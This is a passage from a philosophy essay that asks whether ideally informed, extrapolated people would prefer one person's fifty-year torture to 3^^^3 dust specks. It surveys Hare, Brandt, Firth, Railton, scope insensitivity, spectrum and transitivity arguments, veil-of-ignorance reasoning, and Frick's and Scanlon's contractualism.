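By 1981 Hare thought he had closed this loophole. He now treated an ideal as a preference about how everyone should live, weighted only by its strength and the number of people who share it. If a fanatic's ideal is strong enough to outweigh all the opposing preferences, a utilitarian would endorse it too. If it isn't, and the fanatic acts on it anyway, he is favouring his own preferences over other people's, which Hare regarded as a kind of egoism. According to *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy* (Munzer 1984), Hare concluded that nobody could think critically, in his sense, and still hold opinions inconsistent with utilitarianism.

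People who refuse the torture don't fit this picture well. Bligh has to be willing to be flogged, but they only have to accept a speck in the eye, which most of them would do without hesitation. People who choose the torture have to prescribe fifty years of agony for themselves in the victim's place. The 1963 test therefore seems to favour the specks.

Hare's 1981 argument treats the objection to torture as one more wish to be weighed. A deontologist would say that the prohibition on torture limits what we may do to satisfy wishes, and that its authority doesn't depend on how strongly anyone wants it obeyed. It is also odd to call the objection egoism when the prohibition protects strangers.

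Even if we treat moral convictions as wishes, Hare never settled which wishes count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he left this as "unfinished business" but was inclined to count them all. That would include people's views about their neighbours' diets, the pharaoh Cheops's desire for a big funeral, and bystanders' objections to torture. With those objections included, the sum could favour the specks over the torture, as in the earlier arithmetic.

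Hare explained why the torture answer feels so wrong. He distinguished everyday moral thinking, which relies on simple principles such as "do not kill", from critical thinking. He imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge who could do critical thinking perfectly. People who are short of time and prone to self-deception do better with firm principles, even though an archangel would make exceptions. Extrapolated people would be much closer to archangels, so Hare would not have treated our present reluctance as good evidence of what they would decide.

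Munzer suspects that Hare's utilitarianism nevertheless rests on a substantive moral intuition. This could plausibly be the assumption that preferences count in proportion to their strength, whoever holds them and whatever they are about. Hare would reply that this assumption follows from what "ought" means, and that people who change the meaning are asking a different question. But extrapolated people might decide that they care about that different question instead.

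### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, relied less on the meanings of words and more on psychology. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly thinks about all the relevant available information at the appropriate times. No one may praise, blame or recommend values during the process. For example, someone who fears all dogs because one bit them in childhood would probably lose much of the fear after dwelling on how most dogs behave.

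Brandt then asked which moral code people with only rational desires would support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives. He proposed that an act is wrong if the code that all such people would tend to support prohibits it. He argued that they would support a code whose general acceptance would produce the most happiness. This is rule utilitarianism, which judges rules, rather than single acts, by total welfare. A code for real societies would almost certainly ban torture without an exception for specks, since an exception would invite abuse and nobody would ever need it.

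The argument depends on how benevolent people are after the therapy. Brandt thought that some benevolence would survive, because early in life we learn to be distressed by other people's distress, and true information doesn't undermine this. But some benevolence can fall short of equal concern for everyone. A rich, healthy and selfish person has good reason to support rules against theft and assault, and little reason to support expensive help for people born with severe disabilities. If that person's selfishness survives the therapy, they will support a different code from a perfectly benevolent person. Brandt's definition requires a code that all fully rational people would tend to support, and there may not be one.

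More information could also make someone less benevolent. An official who has never taken a bribe might start to want one after vividly imagining everything the money would buy. Brandt can't reject this result as corrupt, since he designed the therapy to be free of value judgements.

If the therapy removes deontological scruples because people pick them up through childhood praise and punishment, as a utilitarian might hope, it could also remove much of their benevolence, which they learn in the same way. Repeatedly picturing fifty years of torture may well make us more opposed to it, and we can't vividly picture 3^^^3 specks at all.

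Hare borrowed from Brandt the idea that rational people act on the preferences they would have after full exposure to logic and the facts. Daskal worries about combining this idea with Conditional Reflection, partly because knowing what somebody actually wants would no longer tell me which preference to take on, since that exposure might change what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that appealing to idealised preferences gives paternalists a great deal of scope, and that we may have no way to determine what an indefinitely well-informed person would want.

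### Firth's ideal observer

In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), Roderick Firth instead proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them all vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. "Disinterested" means having no special attachment to particular people or things, and "dispassionate" means having no emotions directed at them.

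Firth thus makes the observer impartial by definition. He had a reason, since we discount the judgement of someone with a stake in the outcome, just as we discount that of someone misinformed. This supports a claim about who makes a good moral judge, but it doesn't show that your extrapolated self would be one, because you could learn every fact about your children and love them as much as before.

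An impartial observer also isn't necessarily a utilitarian. Someone without personal attachments might still object to torturing one stranger to spare others a trivial discomfort. To get utilitarianism, we would also have to assume that the observer is equally benevolent towards everyone and adds up their gains and losses, like the sympathetic spectator that John Rawls associated with classical utilitarianism.

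Brandt objected in 1955 that observers who met all of Firth's conditions might still disagree, since normal people have differences that knowledge and impartiality wouldn't remove. On Firth's definition, an act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, so an act that divided the observers would not be right.

### Railton's idealised interests

Peter Railton's 1986 account begins with one person's good. He identifies your good with what a fully and vividly informed version of you would want you to want in your actual position. He doesn't use what that version would want for itself, because someone who knows everything has no use for a map, though you may need one badly. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse, so a better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear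 fluids instead.

This account covers what is good for Lonnie but not how he should treat anyone else. To extend it to morality, Railton asks what would be rational from a social point of view, with everyone's interests counted equally. The result is a form of consequentialism that has equal counting as one of its premises.

Railton also gave a reason to expect real societies to move towards this standpoint. When a society neglects a group's interests, the group becomes discontented, and its unrest pressures everyone else to take those interests into account. This is a plausible account of some moral progress, but the pressure depends on the group's power. A single torture victim can't threaten 3^^^3 people with unrest, and animals and future generations can't revolt.

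### How CEV's conditions compare

Railton's account of a person's good is an "ideal advisor" theory. Philosophers usually use such theories to define what is good for a person. CEV resembles them, but it is a procedure for an AI to follow, so an approximate answer may be good enough.

David Sobel raised an objection in 1994 that applies to both theories. He argued that we can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave us unable to judge another fairly. Someone who had lived first as a monk and then as a soldier might judge both lives differently from someone who had lived them in the opposite order. So there may be several fully informed versions of the same person, with different moral views. One suggested remedy is to extrapolate a person along many paths and let the resulting versions vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. But then we need a rule for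 combining the versions of each person, as well as one for combining the preferences of humanity.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets conditions on an individual's knowledge, consideration of arguments and self-knowledge, but it doesn't require them to be disinterested, as Firth does, or to count everyone's interests equally, as Railton does. Yudkowsky's condition that we be "more the people we wished we were" could make someone impartial if they already wished to be. His condition that we "had grown up farther together" might also widen people's sympathies, depending on how they got on.

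CEV does consult all of humanity, but that impartiality belongs to the procedure, like the combination rule, and not to the people it consults.

### Knowledge without impartiality

Suppose two parents each have a sick child, and there is only one dose of the medicine. Both parents know all the facts, including how the other feels and what each child will suffer, but each still wants the dose for their own child. Neither has made a factual mistake or contradicted themselves, and more facts won't resolve their conflict.

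Arbital gives a more extreme example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It could understand every moral argument and keep making paperclips without any cognitive error. Arbital concludes that a valid moral argument need not persuade every mind. Humans are much more sympathetic than this machine, but if Arbital is right, their sympathy comes from human nature rather than from knowledge.

Hare accepted that anyone can avoid his conclusion by making no moral judgements. The two parents could do this by saying what they want without using the word "ought". So even if every step of Hare's derivation worked, it would apply only to idealised people who chose to make moral judgements.

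Impartiality wouldn't be enough to make ideally informed people utilitarians either. Imagine a population whose members know exactly how the torture and the specks would feel, have considered every argument and understand their own motives. They care equally about everyone, and they all agree that nobody may torture one person to spare any number of others a trivial discomfort. Each would accept a speck to prevent the torture. These people have no false beliefs and meet all of CEV's conditions, and the description contains no obvious contradiction. A utilitarian can reply that real people wouldn't turn out this way, but the idealisation conditions don't establish that prediction about human psychology.

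| Approach | Idealisation condition | Resulting theory | Premise that does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | Full knowledge of everyone's preferences and strict use of "ought" | Preference utilitarianism | Moral judgements cover every position, and preferences from different positions add up |
| Brandt | Desires that survive vivid, repeated exposure to the facts | Rule utilitarianism | The surviving desires are benevolent enough to support one code |
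| Firth | Full knowledge and imagination, with no personal attachments | Left open | The observer is impartial by definition, and utilitarianism also needs equal benevolence and adding up |
| Railton | Full and vivid information about each person's interests | A form of consequentialism | Everyone's interests count equally |
| CEV | More knowledge, faster thinking, closeness to one's own ideals, growing up together | Left open | Any impartiality in people's views must come from the people themselves |

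## Arguments that reflection favours torture over the specks

The imagined population that refuses the torture has no false beliefs and no obvious contradiction in its views. People who choose the torture think this population is making a less obvious mistake, which longer reflection would expose. They have four main arguments. If any one of them works, extrapolated people would at least agree that small harms add up, though that alone would not make them utilitarians.

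### Scope insensitivity

Yudkowsky suspects that people refuse the torture because they can't feel how big 3^^^3 is. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. The argument runs as follows:

1. People refuse the torture mainly because they fail to register the number of specks.
2. A judgement that depends on failing to register something important is a mistake, and clearer thinking would correct it.
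3. Anyone who registered the number would judge the specks to be worse.
4. So people who thought clearly enough would choose the torture.

The evidence for the first premise comes from studies of other judgements. Yudkowsky's *Scope Insensitivity* describes an experiment in which three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. They answered $80, $78 and $88. In another study, a 600-fold increase in the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water only quadrupled what people would pay, from $3.78 to $15.23. People also supported a plan to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees much more strongly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

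Yudkowsky (2008), in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, also cites a study by two Israeli psychologists. People gave far more towards treating one sick child than towards treating a group of eight, although the total needed was the same. On reflection, hardly anyone would say that a child is less worth saving because seven others are also sick. Yudkowsky concludes that the brain doesn't multiply, so people have to do it deliberately.

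Some of these results have other explanations. One reader of *Scope Insensitivity* pointed out that someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans can't pay $1,000,000 to save 100,000, however much they care. People might offer what they consider a fair share of the cost. This could explain the flat payments for birds, but not the refugee result, where the number of lives saved was the same in both versions.

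The third premise is weaker. The people who offered $80 would presumably agree that 200,000 dead birds are much worse than 2,000, so their offers don't fit their own values. People who refuse the torture usually say that no number of specks would be enough to justify it, so they can accept that 3^^^3 specks are vastly worse than a million and still refuse.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can't trust this conviction either. He argues that if a million specks felt only a thousandth as bad to us as a billion did, it isn't clear that we would still hold it. He may be right about some people. But he also notes that a billion years of torture feels about as bad to us as a million, and by the same reasoning we probably underestimate fifty years of torture too. Correcting both errors would still favour choosing the torture if the two harms belong on one scale, but whether they do is what the two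 sides dispute.

An extrapolated person can therefore resist this argument fairly easily. They have to stop treating their first reaction to the specks as strong evidence and find a reason for refusing to choose torture that doesn't depend on their intuitive sense of large numbers.

### The spectrum argument

The spectrum argument avoids this problem by comparing only harms of nearly equal severity. Suppose we make the torture slightly milder but inflict it on a thousand people instead of one. Then we make it slightly milder again and inflict it on a million, and so on.

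1. Replacement: making a harm slightly milder while inflicting it on a thousand times as many people makes things worse.
2. A finite number of these changes leads from fifty years of torture to a speck in the eye.
3. Transitivity: if every stage is worse than the one before it, the last stage is worse than the first.
4. So some finite number of specks is worse than the torture.

A hundred steps would bring us to 1,000^100 = 10^300 people, which is far below 3^^^3. If a hundred steps seem too few to be gradual, we can take a trillion. The number of people would then have about three trillion digits and still be far below 3^^^3.

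Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, built a similar chain from different kinds of injury. He addressed consequentialists who think one person's death is worse than any number of mild headaches. He pointed out that they still think enough mild headaches are worse than one mild ankle sprain. Enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and the chain continues through more serious injuries to mutilation and death.

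Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin each gave a version in which the whole series falls within one life. Carlson quotes Rachels's version in *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox*. It starts with a year of excruciating agony. The next stage is 100 years of slightly milder pain, then 10,000 years of pain milder still, and the series continues to 10^50 years of mild pain. Temkin's version starts with two years of torture and ends with a very long life with a hangnail.

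In his March 2026 version, Bentham's Bulldog says that a hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees is worse than one person in water at 200 degrees, and that 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees is worse still. Nine thousand such steps would bring the temperature down to 110 degrees, with 10^18,000 people in the water.

Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve object that such a series might never reach the mild end, like Achilles never catching the tortoise in Zeno's paradox. Suppose torture has an intensity of 100 and a speck has an intensity of 1. If each step covers half the remaining distance to 10, the series goes 100, 55, 32.5 and never gets below 10. Someone could accept every step without being committed to any conclusion about specks. Carlson answers that we can make every step the same size. If each step lowers the intensity by 0.99, the series reaches the speck in 100 steps. He also doubts that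 people can distinguish infinitely many levels of pain.

### Thresholds

Someone who accepts the second and third premises but refuses the torture must reject Replacement somewhere along the series. They might say that pain changes in kind at a certain point. Critics of Bentham's Bulldog offered analogies from physics. If you keep warming a thimble of water very slightly while adding more molecules, the water will eventually boil away. A trillion radio waves can't dislodge an electron the way a single gamma ray can.

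Bentham's Bulldog, in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, replies that water boils because heat sets off a physical process. He argues that nothing similar makes a harm suddenly count for vastly more, so the threshold gives enormous importance to a tiny difference in pain. One critic, Raph, suggested that the threshold is where pain becomes unbearable and the sufferer would do anything to stop it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the colour of the light might affect whether someone can bear a pain. On Raph's view, changing the light could then be worse than inflicting a barely bearable pain on any number of extra people.

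He also argues that a threshold of intensity isn't enough. Suppose one person has a pain just above the threshold for ten minutes. Each step shortens the pain by a second and inflicts it on 100,000 times as many people. After 599 steps, about 10^2,995 people have a one-second pain. It seems worse for each of them to have a ten-minute pain just below the threshold instead. To block this argument, someone has to say either that an imperceptibly milder pain lasting 600 times as long is no worse, or that at some point cutting one second outweighs multiplying the victims by 100,000.

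The threshold could be vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. On a common view of vagueness, some single removal does turn the heap into something else, but there is no fact about which one. Norcross discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man attached to a machine with 1,001 settings, each of which delivers imperceptibly more current than the last. The man gets $10,000 for every step up, yet at the top he would give back all the money to return to zero. Norcross points out that the man isn't screaming at zero and is screaming a lot at 1,000. So there must be some setting at which it stops being clearly true that he isn't screaming.

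Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think badness can be vague in this way. Even if it can, a vague threshold only spreads the jump over several steps. Somewhere in that range, a few tiny reductions in pain must still outweigh an arbitrarily large increase in the number of victims.

He also claims that our intuitions are more reliable about general principles than about single cases. If our intuitions are right 90% of the time, a true principle that covers a hundred cases will look wrong in about ten of them, so one apparent counterexample shouldn't worry us much. But this reasoning also helps those who refuse the torture. If Replacement failed at one step in a hundred, it would still look right at nearly all of them, much as it does now. Someone who was 99% sure of each of the hundred steps, and treated them as independent, should be only about 37% sure that they all hold. The steps aren't independent,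 and some people are confident of the principle as a whole, but being nearly sure of each step is not enough to be sure of the conclusion.

### Lexical priority

Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, uses an account of human well-being to defend the view that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life. He admits that the argument against this view is valid and that its premises seem firmly entrenched.

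We could say that fifty years of torture destroys nearly everything a person might do with their life, while a speck interferes with none of it. A threshold between the two would then separate harms that ruin a life from harms that merely interrupt it. That purpose answers the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary, though ruining a life is also a matter of degree.

The main problem with giving torture strict priority arises when the priority extends to risks, which violates continuity. Bentham's Bulldog, following the philosopher Michael Huemer, asks us to choose between preventing everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe and having a one in Rayo's number chance of preventing one torture. Rayo's number is so large that this chance is practically zero, but someone who gives torture strict priority must choose it. They also couldn't scratch an itch if doing so raised anyone's chance of being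 tortured by one in a googolplex.

Yudkowsky objects that lower-priority harms would then never affect what anyone did. He cites a remark by the computer scientist Peter Norvig about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose First Law forbids harming humans or letting them come to harm. If this law had strict priority, some tiny risk to a human would always settle the decision, and the robots would never appear to follow their other laws.

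One reply is that tiny risks of torture come with similar chances of great joy, so the two roughly cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly, because any remaining difference would override every speck and headache in the world.

Another reply is to ignore very small chances, say those below one in a trillion. But if a person accepts a trillion independent risks of about this size, each to avoid one speck, the probability that at least one of them leads to torture is about 63%. Huemer's argument also relies on small risks adding up. Suppose the choice about toes arises separately in each of Rayo's number of galaxies. If preventing the stubbed toes is better in every galaxy, whatever happens elsewhere, then it is better to do so in all of them. Together, these choices prevent an enormous number of stubbed toes instead of about one torture. So someone who accepts the tiny risk in one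 galaxy but rejects this conclusion has to say that the better choice there depends on unrelated events in distant galaxies.

Some weaker views have this problem too. On one such view, a single torture is not worse than every number of slightly milder ones, but some larger number of tortures is worse than any number of the milder ones. Replacement then holds when there are few victims and fails when there are many, so whether it is worse to replace one person's pain with a thousand slightly milder pains would depend on how many strangers were suffering elsewhere.

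The philosopher Ibrahim Dagher prefers bounded aggregation, as in the earlier example where successive specks counted for ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. He still gives the ordinary additive view a probability of about 0.4. Bentham's Bulldog objects that if the same rule applies to torture, enough torture in other galaxies would make torturing many more people on Earth less bad than the first speck. Dagher could limit the rule to minor harms, but he would then have to say which harms are minor, and the series includes every degree of harm between a speck and torture.

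### Denying transitivity

Rachels and Temkin instead accept every step in the series but hold that the mild pain at the end is better than the agony at the start. Rachels (1998) grants that transitivity is very appealing, but argues that it is false. One reason, which he takes from Temkin, is that different factors can matter in different comparisons. We compare two almost equally intense pains mainly by how long they last or how many people suffer them, but the difference in intensity matters most when we compare agony with a hangnail.

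Norcross shows what this could mean in practice with a runaway trolley of three cars. If the driver does nothing, one car will go down each of three tracks. He can instead send all three down a single track, which will either kill one person, break a million people's legs, or give ten billion people mild headaches, depending on the track he picks. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Each of these options is then worse than one of the others. Doing nothing is worse than any of them because it causes all three harms, so everything the driver could do is wrong.

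Someone with circular preferences can also lose money. If you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, you might pay a penny for each exchange and end up with your original item and three pennies less. Jacob Nebel raises another problem in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017). He uses a series that includes both good and bad experiences to argue that people who deny transitivity must say that something good is worse than something that isn't good.

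Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, offers a less radical response. He suggests that some options are incommensurate in value, and that a person choosing between them may rationally stay with what they have. Someone could then refuse to move along part of the series without believing that "worse than" is circular. But if the torture and the specks were themselves incommensurate, neither would be worse, whereas people who refuse the torture usually think that it is worse.

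In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample*, Voorhoeve explains circular preferences by a mental shortcut based on similarity, in which we tend to ignore a small difference in intensity and choose by the large difference in duration. He concludes that the examples don't give us good reason to believe that "better than" can be circular. But the shortcut also casts doubt on Replacement, because every step in the series involves a small difference that we would tend to ignore. Each side can therefore explain the other's intuition psychologically, and extrapolated people would know both explanations.

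They would have to give up at least one of Replacement, transitivity and their refusal. Denying transitivity would probably not help them within CEV, which acts only on wishes that don't contradict themselves. If extrapolated people ranked these harms in a circle, CEV might have no coherent wish to follow. Rejecting Replacement would at least leave them with a consistent ranking, though one with a surprising jump.

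### Repeating the choice

Derek Parfit, in "Justifiability to Each Person" (2003), argued that refusing to add up small benefits can leave everybody worse off. Consider a community of a million people:

1. Suppose it is right to give one person an extra year of life rather than give each of the other 999,999 people an extra minute.
2. If so, it is right to make the same choice every time it arises, with a different person receiving the year each time.
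3. If the choice arises a million times, once for each person, this policy gives everyone less extra life than the alternative would.
4. It can't be right to follow a policy that is worse for everyone.
5. So the supposition is false.

Each person gains one year and forgoes 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years, so they end up 329 days worse off than if the community had always chosen the minutes. The same calculation works if we replace extra life with relief from a year or a minute of the same pain.

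The second premise is the disputed one. A series of acts can be harmful without each act being wrong. Taking one painkiller is safe, for example, but taking fifty in an hour is not. Parfit's defenders can reply that painkillers interact inside the body, while one person's extra year doesn't change the value of anybody else's minute. But the rounds could still be morally connected. Over the full series, everyone who gives up a minute gets a year in another round. If the choice arises only once, the person who loses the year gets nothing in return. One could therefore choose the minutes in a long series and the year in a single case.

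The drawback of this answer is that it makes the right choice depend on how often people have faced similar choices and will face them again. Two communities could make identical choices with identical effects, and one could be acting wrongly because of what it will do next year.

The argument is also hard to apply to the specks. Suppose 3^^^3 people each face the torture in turn, and everyone else accepts a speck each time to prevent it. Each person avoids one torture and receives 3^^^3 − 1 specks, spread over an unimaginably long life. Whether this is worse for them depends on how many specks they would accept to escape their own torture. On the numbers used earlier, the break-even point is a trillion specks, or nearly 32,000 years of mild irritation if each speck lasted a second. Some people would prefer the torture at that point, but Temkin thinks that a hangnail for any length of time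 is better than two years of torture.

Anyone who agrees with Temkin can accept the policy without making themselves worse off by their own standards. Parfit's argument works for years and minutes because they are different amounts of the same thing. It extends to specks and torture only if we assume that enough specks would be worse than the torture even within a single life, which the spectrum argument was supposed to establish.

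### Agreement before the outcome is known

The last argument appeals to what everyone would accept for their own sake:

1. To avoid a speck, each person would accept a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of fifty years of torture.
2. If we choose the torture and pick its victim at random from the 3^^^3 people, each of them has exactly this chance.
3. It is right to choose what everyone prefers for their own sake, given their prospects.
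4. It makes no moral difference whether we picked the victim at random.
5. So it is right to choose the torture over the specks.

The first premise fits how people behave, since they accept far larger risks for small conveniences. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog suggested imagining a chance of torture a googol (10^100) times smaller than the chance that a stranger breaks into your house in the next few minutes and tortures you. You would hardly put up with a speck to remove that chance.

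Dagher doesn't think he would accept even a one in Rayo's number chance of torture to get an ordinary speck instead of a slightly worse one. This is consistent, but it brings back the difficulty with scratching an itch. Another critic, Skeptasmic, wrote that almost everyone would accept a speck to prevent any chance of *someone else* being tortured, even if they were certain to be safe themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if people could learn about the torture without the knowledge harming them, they should prefer the torture to the specks. But these people may object to what happens to the victim rather than to the distress of knowing about it. That objection would be a moral preference, and the third premise leaves out moral preferences.

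Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues from risk without requiring that everyone agree. He thinks most people would accept that one death is better than five million people each facing a one in a million risk of death, since we would expect about five of them to die. He thinks they would also accept that it is better for five million people to face this risk than for enough people to have a day-long headache. By transitivity, one death is better than all those headaches.

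We make similar trade-offs in public life. Norcross gives the example of higher speed limits, which add a little convenience for many people and kill a few. Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006), points out that coal miners risk their lives to heat our homes, and that we know some will die horribly, but few of us think we must give up electricity. These examples show that people accept small risks spread across many people, but not that they would sacrifice someone they had already identified. Miners are also paid for taking the risk.

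### Harsanyi and Rawls on choice under ignorance

Harsanyi and John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), both tried to make people impartial by asking them to imagine that they don't know who they are. Kariv and Zame explain in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance* (2008) that theories of this kind ask fair-minded people to choose for society as if from behind a veil of ignorance. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about how someone in this position should choose.

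Harsanyi said that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected utility. With N people, this means maximising average utility, which gives the same ranking as total utility when the population is fixed. On the earlier numbers, each person's expected loss is 1,000,000/N from the torture and 0.000001 from the specks, so the torture is again the better choice once N exceeds a trillion.

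Rawls's parties know much less about themselves. Rawls, as quoted in *The veil of ignorance* (Kluth 2009), excludes knowledge of "their conceptions of the good or their special psychological propensities". So they don't know whether they enjoy gambling, and Rawls also gives them no basis for assigning probabilities to being one person or another. He argued that they should be guided by maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is fifty years of torture under one option and a speck under the other, so maximin favours the specks for every N.

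Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd as a general rule. If you had a dull job offer in New York and a much better one in Chicago that you would have to fly to, the plane might crash. Under maximin, you should therefore take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. Rawls replied that he had not meant the rule for small-scale decisions. His parties choose principles for a society's basic institutions, which will shape their whole lives. So we can't infer a Rawlsian answer to the specks case directly from maximin, although the contrast shows how much depends on the rule for choosing under ignorance.

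We might hope for a compromise in which people behind the veil are cautious but not as cautious as maximin requires. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who works on decisions under risk, has developed a theory that lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. For example, they might square the probability of escaping the torture before using it in the calculation. Their loss from the torture option is then

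1,000,000 × (1 − (1 − 1/N)²)

For large N this is about 2,000,000/N. The torture now becomes the better choice at two trillion people instead of one trillion. Other moderate kinds of caution also only change the number at which the answer switches. To refuse the torture for every N, a person must give it a fixed minimum weight above zero, however small its probability, which again violates continuity.

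| Rule for choosing behind the veil | When it selects the torture |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal chances | When N is more than a trillion |
| Squared chance of escaping the torture | When N is more than about two trillion |
| Maximin | Never |

Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects Buchak's use of the equal-chance assumption. Buchak believes her version of utilitarianism avoids Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism blurs the distinction between persons. When someone chooses among their own possible futures, the person who suffers the harm if unlucky is the same person who would have had the benefit if lucky. In the specks case, one person suffers all the harm and other people receive all the benefit.

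The idealisation conditions include neither Harsanyi's kind of ignorance nor Rawls's, so they don't favour either view. An extrapolated person might choose to reason from behind a veil of ignorance because it seemed fair, but they would first have to decide which veil to use.

### The ex post reply

Under the premises about agreement, the choice is judged ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Many people who refuse the torture judge it ex post, by what each person ends up suffering. A random draw gives everyone a minute chance of being the victim, but it guarantees that somebody will be. If each of N people instead faced an independent 1 in N risk, there would be about a 37% chance that nobody would be tortured.

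Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2013) turned this into an argument against relying on ex ante agreement. They argue that if you lack some information but know which option you would choose once you had it, you should choose that option now. Suppose you would refuse the torture if you knew that the victim was Ann, or Bob, or anybody else. You know that the victim will be someone, so you should refuse it now.

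This reply suits extrapolation, since extrapolated people are supposed to decide as they would with fuller information. If that information includes the victim's name, agreement is no longer unanimous, because one person knows that they face fifty years of torture. However, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument only extends a refusal to torture known victims to cases where the victim is unknown. It doesn't show that the refusal was right, so it won't persuade someone who would choose to torture Ann even if they knew she was the victim.

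Resisting ex ante agreement also has a drawback. If people really would accept the tiny risk of torture, refusing the torture gives everyone a prospect they consider worse. An extrapolated person who refuses must be willing to do this for the sake of someone nobody can yet identify.

### Frick's defence of ex ante contractualism

Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's complaints before or after the outcome is known. An ex post contractualist compares the complaint of whoever ends up harmed with the complaints of everyone else. Johann Frick argued against this in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), partly because it would forbid many ordinary activities. Flying planes overhead will eventually kill someone on the ground, and that person's complaint is far stronger than any passenger's complaint about having to travel more slowly. On Frick's ex ante version, each person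 can object only to the prospects an action gives them.

In one of Frick's cases, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. The first vaccine is certain to save them all but will leave each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children will die if we use the second, but it may still give every child better prospects than the first. A parent who cared only about their own child could reasonably choose it, and Frick thinks we can justify it to each child on the same grounds. If we knew in advance which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail to protect, those children would have a decisive complaint against it, and we should use the first.

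By this reasoning, a contractualist could choose the torture over the specks if nobody knew who the victim would be. Each person would be trading the certainty of a speck for a negligible risk of torture, so none would have a strong complaint. A contractualist who followed Frick would then reach the same verdict as a utilitarian without adding up anyone's harms, but would choose the specks if the victim were known.

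Frick also limits what a lottery can justify. He requires each action in a plan to be justifiable to everyone when someone carries it out. Choosing subjects for a lethal medical experiment by lot fails this test, even if everyone benefited from the chance of a cure, because by the time of the experiment the chosen subjects no longer face only a small risk. The same test would rule out picking a torture victim by lot if somebody then had to carry out the torture.

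## Theories that refuse to add up small harms

Extrapolated people who refused the torture would want to know which harms add up and which don't, and their answer would also have to work for deaths, injuries and headaches. Philosophers have developed several theories that could give such an answer. Some limit how we may add up people's losses. Others limit what we may do to people, which is a separate matter but can also lead to choosing the specks.

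### Scanlon and the transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon, a Harvard philosopher, gave contractualism its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In one of his examples, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting very painful electric shocks. We can either free him by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes or leave him there until the match ends. According to the online encyclopedia Politika, utilitarian reasoning requires us to add up the lost enjoyment of the viewers, who may number in the millions, and compare it with Jones's pain. With enough viewers, the total favours leaving him there. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching.

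He reaches this verdict by comparing complaints one pair at a time. Jones can object to a principle that would leave him in agony, while each viewer can object to interrupting the match only because of their own lost fifteen minutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, a reasonable person withdraws an objection when they see that every alternative would burden somebody else more. A person's pain, by contrast, doesn't go away when they learn that someone else's is worse. Once every viewer has withdrawn, none of their complaints remain to be added up. In the specks case, each of the 3^^^3 people would likewise withdraw their complaint about a speck.

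Scanlon wants us to be able to justify our conduct to each person separately, so nobody may object on behalf of the whole audience, and no single viewer suffers the audience's total loss. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) imagines us telling someone who complained about a principle that we took their reasons for objecting as seriously as anyone else's.

A utilitarian could say this to Jones too, since the sum counts his pain in full. So the aim of justifying ourselves to everyone doesn't rule out adding. Van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, makes a similar point using Mark Timmons's distinction between "formal" contractualism, a method of justification that even a consequentialist could use, and Scanlon's "substantive" version, which is a rival to consequentialism. Scanlon's theory excludes utilitarianism only for someone who already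 accepts its restriction to individual complaints. Van Gils also quotes Joseph Raz's remark that an interest in aggregation drew Scanlon to contractualism, so the verdict about Jones looks more like a starting point of the theory than a conclusion from it.

This wouldn't trouble Scanlon, who begins with the moral judgements that seem true on reflection, looks for principles that explain them, and revises either when they conflict. Extrapolated people could do the same, but those who began without the conviction about Jones would have less reason to become contractualists.

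The theory also judges principles rather than single acts, which complicates its answer about the specks. Scanlon accepts that small harms add up within one person's life. If many people each pollute the air a little, the combined effect on you may be serious, and you can object to a principle that permits such pollution. A single choice gives each person at most one speck, but if the choice kept arising, as in the earlier argument about repetition, each person might have a strong complaint about their own accumulated specks.

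Judging principles also helps Scanlon answer an objection from Derek Parfit. Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. If we compare only these two losses, White's complaint is stronger, and Grey must give up the organ. Scanlon replies that under a principle requiring this, White couldn't count on keeping the organ either, because someone else might need it more. Everyone has reason to want secure possession of their own body. Without some such reply, a theory that sides with whoever has the most to lose becomes extremely demanding. Scanlon concedes that his original formulation has "some serious problems", and he doesn't claim that these repairs remove all of them.

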